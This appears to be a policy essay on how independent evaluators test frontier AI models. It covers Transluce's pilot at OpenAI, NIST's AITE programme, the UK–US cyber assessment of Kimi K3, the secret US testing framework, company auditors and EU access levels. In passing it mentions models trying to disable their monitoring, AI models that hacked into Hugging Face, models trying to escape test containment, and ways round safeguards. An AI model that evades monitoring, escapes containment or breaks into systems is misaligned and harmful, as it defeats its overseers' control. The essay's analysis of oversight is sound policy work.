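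Transluce has published unusually detailed terms for the six weeks its staff will spend reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one such model. The full version of the report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

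Two months earlier, an open letter had proposed narrower limits. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.

| Terms | Who may publish | Who may redact | Must every result appear? |
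|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's speaker evaluations | NIST, without names; each team, its own results | NIST withholds the names | Yes in NIST's plot of the 2006 core test, but teams may keep quiet about theirs |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2025 | No rule | No rule | No |
| SecureBio, applying AEF-1 | SecureBio | SecureBio, after the developer points out business secrets | No, only where SecureBio finds disclosure appropriate |
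| OpenAI's guidance, May 2026 | No rule | No rule | No |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | The evaluator | Temporary redaction for listed reasons | No explicit duty |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI may request redactions | No, results on internal-only models stay private |

The difference between the letter and the pilot is a few words. Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public information. If Transluce found that one of OpenAI's tests misses half of all deceptive answers, that finding would be non-public until the report came out. OpenAI may never use the clause to withhold such a finding, but the wording doesn't rule it out. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then, as a final appeal, to OpenAI's own board committee.

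The pilot has a good safeguard against undisclosed cuts. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Readers who know that something is missing can at least give less weight to the rest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's work, and calls it essential.

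A right to publish is also worth less if the evaluator is afraid to use it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who gets a job offer from the company he is testing and worries that a harsh report would lose him both the job and the next invitation. He argues that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest overlook pending job offers and recent employment, and that the standard can't stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators. The piece is a polemic, and it describes how a captured evaluation could happen but doesn't show that one has. Still, the worry about future access is reasonable, because an outside evaluator can test an unreleased model only if its developer allows it. The open letter asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.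 The teams in NIST's speech evaluations had no such hold over NIST, because it did not need an invitation from any of them.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for maximum transparency and asks evaluators to state what they were testing for and which kind of user the test represents. UK AISI's summary of the argument notes exceptions, including test data on weapons or cyberattacks and insights into how to get around safeguards. These details should stay secret because publishing them could help attackers and contaminate later tests.

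These exceptions cover questions and methods, and seldom require anyone to hide a score. An evaluator can report that a model completed 14 of 40 cyberattack-planning tasks without releasing the tasks. Publishing a score is sometimes dangerous too, for instance when it reveals that a model already in public use has a weakness nobody has fixed, and a delay is then reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published.

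Software security researchers have long set a deadline, commonly about 90 days, for a company to repair a flaw. They then publish whether or not the company has repaired it. Without a fixed date, the company could keep the finding quiet by never finishing the repair. An evaluator testing a new AI model also needs to know whether the deadline can fall after the launch, because the first users would then rely on a model with a fault that the evaluator and the developer both know about.

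Withholding names to attract participants is harder to justify for frontier models than it was for speech technology. A researcher could learn from NIST's 2006 plot how good the technology had become without knowing whose system was whose, but a hospital choosing a model needs to know which one failed. Anonymity would also protect participants less, because readers could more easily guess who had a bad result in a campaign with five companies than in one with 36 sites.

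Still, developers can refuse to take part, and they may all do so if an organizer insists on publishing everything. Withholding company names could be an acceptable compromise if it gets internal models tested, since the public now learns almost nothing about them. An organizer might report, for example, that two of five unreleased models had tried to disable their monitoring. Legislators would learn something important from this without any company being identified publicly, as long as the organizer gave the names to a regulator. A company should lose its anonymity once it releases the model or cites the result in public.

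None of the frontier terms in the table requires every result to be published, and this is the easiest gap for an organizer to close. Before testing begins, the organizer could publish a list of the tests and the model versions they will cover. Afterwards it would add an entry for each one, even if the entry reads only "withheld for security reasons" or "no valid result". If a developer ran ten tests and mentioned only the best three, readers would see that the other seven were missing. The list would reveal nothing hazardous, and it would have disclosed the other 26 versions of Llama 4.

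The organizer could also keep NIST's restriction on advertising but drop the unnamed curves. It would publish each result with a sentence saying what the result supports, such as "the model did not complete these tasks within this budget". Developers could quote the result only with that sentence, and the organizer would publicly correct any company that restated it as "independently proven safe". With NIST's disclaimers, readers have to make that correction themselves.

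## Who runs such campaigns for frontier AI now

No government is known to run a full campaign of this kind to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities or misalignment. NIST has a new programme with most of the right methods, but it has not applied them to these risks. Government safety institutes do test for these risks, but usually one model at a time. The US government also has a testing framework, which it has kept secret.

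### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST launched AITE in July 2026. NIST (2026) describes it as a neutral host for tests, with two ways to take part. A data provider brings a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and learns how well leading models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data.

In the speaker evaluations, NIST had to arrange for new recordings, which was slow and expensive. A hospital or a physics laboratory may already hold data that no model has trained on, but lack the staff and computers to run a careful test. The data-provider track could therefore give NIST a cheap supply of hidden tests. Providers would know the answers to the tests they supply, so NIST should not let them enter models in those tests.

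NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tasks, all of which combine text and images.

| Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human DNA | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost |

All three test whether a model can do a useful job, as the speaker evaluations did, and none tests a dangerous capability or alignment.

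NIST plans four phases. In the first, it will accept very few outside tests and models while it practises working with their owners. It will then widen the range of tasks, increase the number of tests and models, and finally keep adding tests as needs change. It hopes to reach hundreds of tasks, but has set no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and how many people take part.

NIST says it will post a result for every submitted system, with the names of the model and the organization and a measure of uncertainty. This is stricter than the rules of the speaker evaluations, where teams were allowed to withhold poor results. But as of August 2026, the only published scores were for "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. These scores show that NIST can run the tests, but not whether leading developers will submit their models.

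In principle, a biosecurity laboratory could offer a hidden test of dangerous knowledge to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST promises to protect AITE data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that is not classified. This may be enough for many safety tests, but not for classified questions about weapons.

### Joint testing by government institutes

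The clearest recent example of government safety testing involves Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download the weights by 27 July. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published their joint findings on 23 July and updated them in August.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. In one, ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and tries to turn it into a working attack. The test has 41 flaws and gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the downloadable model with the strongest cyber abilities a month earlier. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models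 reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Given up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 to step 11. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

The institutes' main finding was that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the leading models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models had completed it in six and seven. The comparison is fair, but it is a poor guide to the danger, because a single success proves that Kimi K3 can carry out the attack. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

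The failures in ExploitBench are weaker evidence. By the rule of three, a model that fails all 41 tasks could still have a success rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks. The institutes also ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. UK AISI planned to run its own set of cyber tests once the weights were public.

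The assessment has several strengths of an organizer-run campaign. Neither institute sells a model, both tests allowed comparisons with other models, and the institutes published uncertainty ranges for ExploitBench. They explained that the simulated network has no defenders, doesn't penalize the attacker for setting off alarms, and deliberately includes a route for the attacker, so readers could see how far the result applied.

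The assessment's main weakness is that ExploitBench is public, so contamination may have distorted the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models. It was also a one-off, not a regular round that developers could prepare for. The US government has a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones, which makes a second country's involvement valuable.

More countries cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI reports that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice. In a 2025 exercise, members ran shared tests of AI agents in several languages, mainly to compare testing methods rather than to rank models. This resembles the early work of NIST's speech programme, when people had to agree on a procedure before scores could mean much. But comparing methods is not enough to establish whether an upcoming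 model is safe to release.

### CAISI and the unpublished US framework

CAISI would be the natural organizer of an American campaign because it belongs to NIST and has tested frontier models. But its budget is small and its role is uncertain. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director, and two former officials said the White House had recently asked it to report informally to one of the White House's own offices. It has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

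According to the same story, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking in August why its reports on particular AI systems had stopped. However, the centre updated the Kimi K3 assessment that month, and it asked for comments on draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November. Uplift tests measure how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it.

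The centre's partnership with Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, has also produced DualChem, a test of chemistry risks described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta bought nearly half of Scale in 2025, so an organizer using the test would have to make sure Meta could not access the answers.

In June, President Trump signed an executive order that moved much of the work to other agencies. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that the order gives CAISI no role. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. They were also to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release.

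The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes its contents, based on accounts from people briefed on them. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models such as Kimi K3. During the review, the models must stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who uses them.

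Outsiders have had little success getting more information. In September, a group of organizations asked the president in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to release the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents.

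The government can reasonably keep the cyberattack tasks secret, but it could still publish its rules and metric, as NIST did for the speaker evaluations. Without them, if the government announced that a model had passed its review, outsiders could not tell whether the model had attempted 20 attacks or 2,000, or what result would have counted as a failure.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Combining these jobs is not necessarily a problem, since NIST also sets the task and scores the results in its own campaigns. The difference is that speech researchers could read NIST's rules in advance and check its scoring against the answer key afterwards. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess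 the standards. These centres don't depend on developers' money and have staff who can work with classified material, so they could check the NSA's work without making it public.

### Auditors chosen by the companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House in September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

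By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee that reviews its compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

An auditor can examine things that a test does not cover, such as whether a company followed its own release procedure. But six companies each hiring an auditor is not an organizer-run campaign. Unless the auditors agree on common tests, one might spend a month trying to break a model's safeguards while another reads the company's documents, and both could report no serious problems. Each company also chooses its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to avoid upsetting their clients.

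Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is still a good one. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes an independent body that would accredit evaluators and arrange their funding. If that body also assigned evaluators to companies, it would remove much of the financial pressure on evaluators.

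The table compares the American programmes and the Kimi K3 assessment with the main features of a campaign.

| | Unseen test data | Rules | Models compared on one test | Public results | Tests for serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITE | Yes | Published beforehand | Planned | Yes, by name | No |
| Kimi K3 assessment | In part | Methods published with the results | Yes | Yes, by name | Cyberattacks |
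| US framework | Classified | Secret | Unknown | None announced | Cyberattacks |
| Accord's auditors | Not specified | Not specified | None announced | Not specified | Not specified |

### Access under the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. The Code says this may mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, but does not explain what any of these involves. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access that correspond to these terms.

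| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | See some internals, such as the probabilities of possible words | Substantial | A significant rise in ability |
| AL3 | See all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A very large rise in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

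The levels would make claims about outside testing easier to judge. A company could no longer say only that experts had tested its model, because readers would ask at which level. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. It can also prevent exaggerated findings by giving evaluators the information to design better tests.

Deeper access also makes leaks more likely and takes more of the developer's staff time. An evaluator who can train a model further may learn how to defeat its safeguards, and one who works for several companies may carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, can probably deal with most of these problems.

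Developers are likely to disagree about when AL3 applies. A pre-release safety test has little point if its result can't affect the release, so the last condition in the table seems to cover nearly every such test. The levels also describe only what an evaluator can see. An evaluator with full access could still run a poor test, for example by using public questions and never publishing the answers. A regulator that adopted the levels would need separate rules on hidden data, scoring and publication.

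### Reasons to take part

Speech laboratories that took part in NIST's evaluations received recordings they could later use for training, attended a workshop closed to outsiders and found out how good their rivals were. A good result could impress the government organizations that attended the workshops. In DARPA's earlier speech programme, the sponsor of the tests also paid for the research.

Most of these rewards would mean little to a frontier developer. It already has far more data than an organizer could offer, and it doesn't need a research grant. The organizer also can't hand over the answers to a weapons test afterwards. A good result in a safety test may only mean that nothing alarming happened, whereas in a speech evaluation it meant that the system worked well.

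A frontier campaign might also have only five or six companies to choose from. NIST could lose one of its 36 speaker recognition teams and still have a useful evaluation, but if the two strongest AI companies refused to take part, a frontier campaign would miss the models that matter most.

A legal requirement is the most dependable way to make companies take part, because it also applies to those that expect a bad result. The American order rules this out for now. It states that the framework is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

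The government can pressure companies even without a licensing law. Forlini reports that in June it effectively used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, then worked with the company on security before they returned. The government worked closely with OpenAI before its next release in July, and Google gave the government early access to a model later that month. OpenAI and Google might have cooperated anyway, but after June a developer had good reason to think refusing could delay a launch. Such pressure can work quickly, but without published rules a company can't know what would satisfy the government, or whether its rivals face the same demands.

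**Procurement** would be more predictable. A government department could buy only models evaluated in a named campaign, and large companies could put the same condition in their contracts. Sales already give developers a reason to enter NIST's face recognition tests. A purchasing condition would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and a developer with enough other customers could ignore it.

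Insurance could have a similar effect if insurers charged less to cover tested models. They would first need evidence that test results predict losses, and little such evidence exists for rare catastrophes. Insurance is therefore more promising for common failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files, than for an attack that kills thousands of people.

Reputation may matter more than it did in speech research because the public can easily notice when one of five famous companies is missing from a campaign. But if all five stay away, none stands out. A company may also prefer bad publicity for refusing to take part over a published finding that its model can attack a power grid.

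An organizer could also offer to save developers work. A company may now have to negotiate access separately with Britain's institute, the US government and several private evaluators. If governments agreed to accept the results of one campaign, the company would need to prepare its model and security arrangements only once. The international network would be a sensible place to negotiate such an agreement, since its members already compare testing methods.

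Any reward should depend on taking part fully, not on a low danger score. If a contract required a score below some limit, a developer would gain by giving testers a weak harness or too few attempts. The organizer should certify that the developer supplied the right version, the agreed access and enough computing time, and leave the buyer to judge the result.

### Time, cost and containment

NIST could publish the timetable for a speaker recognition evaluation months ahead, but frontier developers release models on different dates and often want to launch soon after training ends. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

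UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, reports that automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they raised concerns, tests with more human effort took another one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests could take several weeks more. Testing a model in all three ways could easily take more than the 30 days in the American framework. With less than a week, an evaluator might not finish checking the automated results.

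The organizer can save time by preparing the tests, software and legal agreements before the model arrives. It can also practise on an earlier version, as long as it repeats the important tests on the final one. UK AISI has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough and shifts the remaining effort to where results are still uncertain. These measures don't help if experts need three weeks to find a way around the safeguards. AITE tests models in order of arrival as capacity allows, which would be a problem for a developer with a fixed launch date. A safety campaign would need spare capacity, or an agreement that the developer won't launch the model before the result is ready.

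New hidden tests are expensive for a small institute. If an expert task cost $5,000 to write and check, a set of 300 would cost $1.5 million, or 15% of CAISI's annual funding. If the tasks passed through a developer's servers in plain text, the organizer might have to replace them before testing the next model. A secure enclave like the one in Google DeepMind's pilot could make the tasks last longer, so paying for it may be cheaper than writing new ones.

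The organizer also has to contain the models it tests, which NIST never had to do with speaker recognition software. Forlini reports that OpenAI confirmed its models had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and that Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents. AITE's sequestered environment is meant to keep test data from developers, but an environment for testing cyberattacks must also keep the model from reaching anyone else's computers, even when it is trying to escape.

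A closed model usually runs on its developer's machines, so the organizer may have to rely on the developer for part of this containment. The organizer should first inspect the developer's setup, try to break out of the environment with ordinary hacking tools, and have its own means of stopping a run. If the organizer receives the weights instead, it needs enough computing power to run the model and enough security to prevent theft. Few evaluators have both, which is a practical reason for several governments to share one well-protected testing site.
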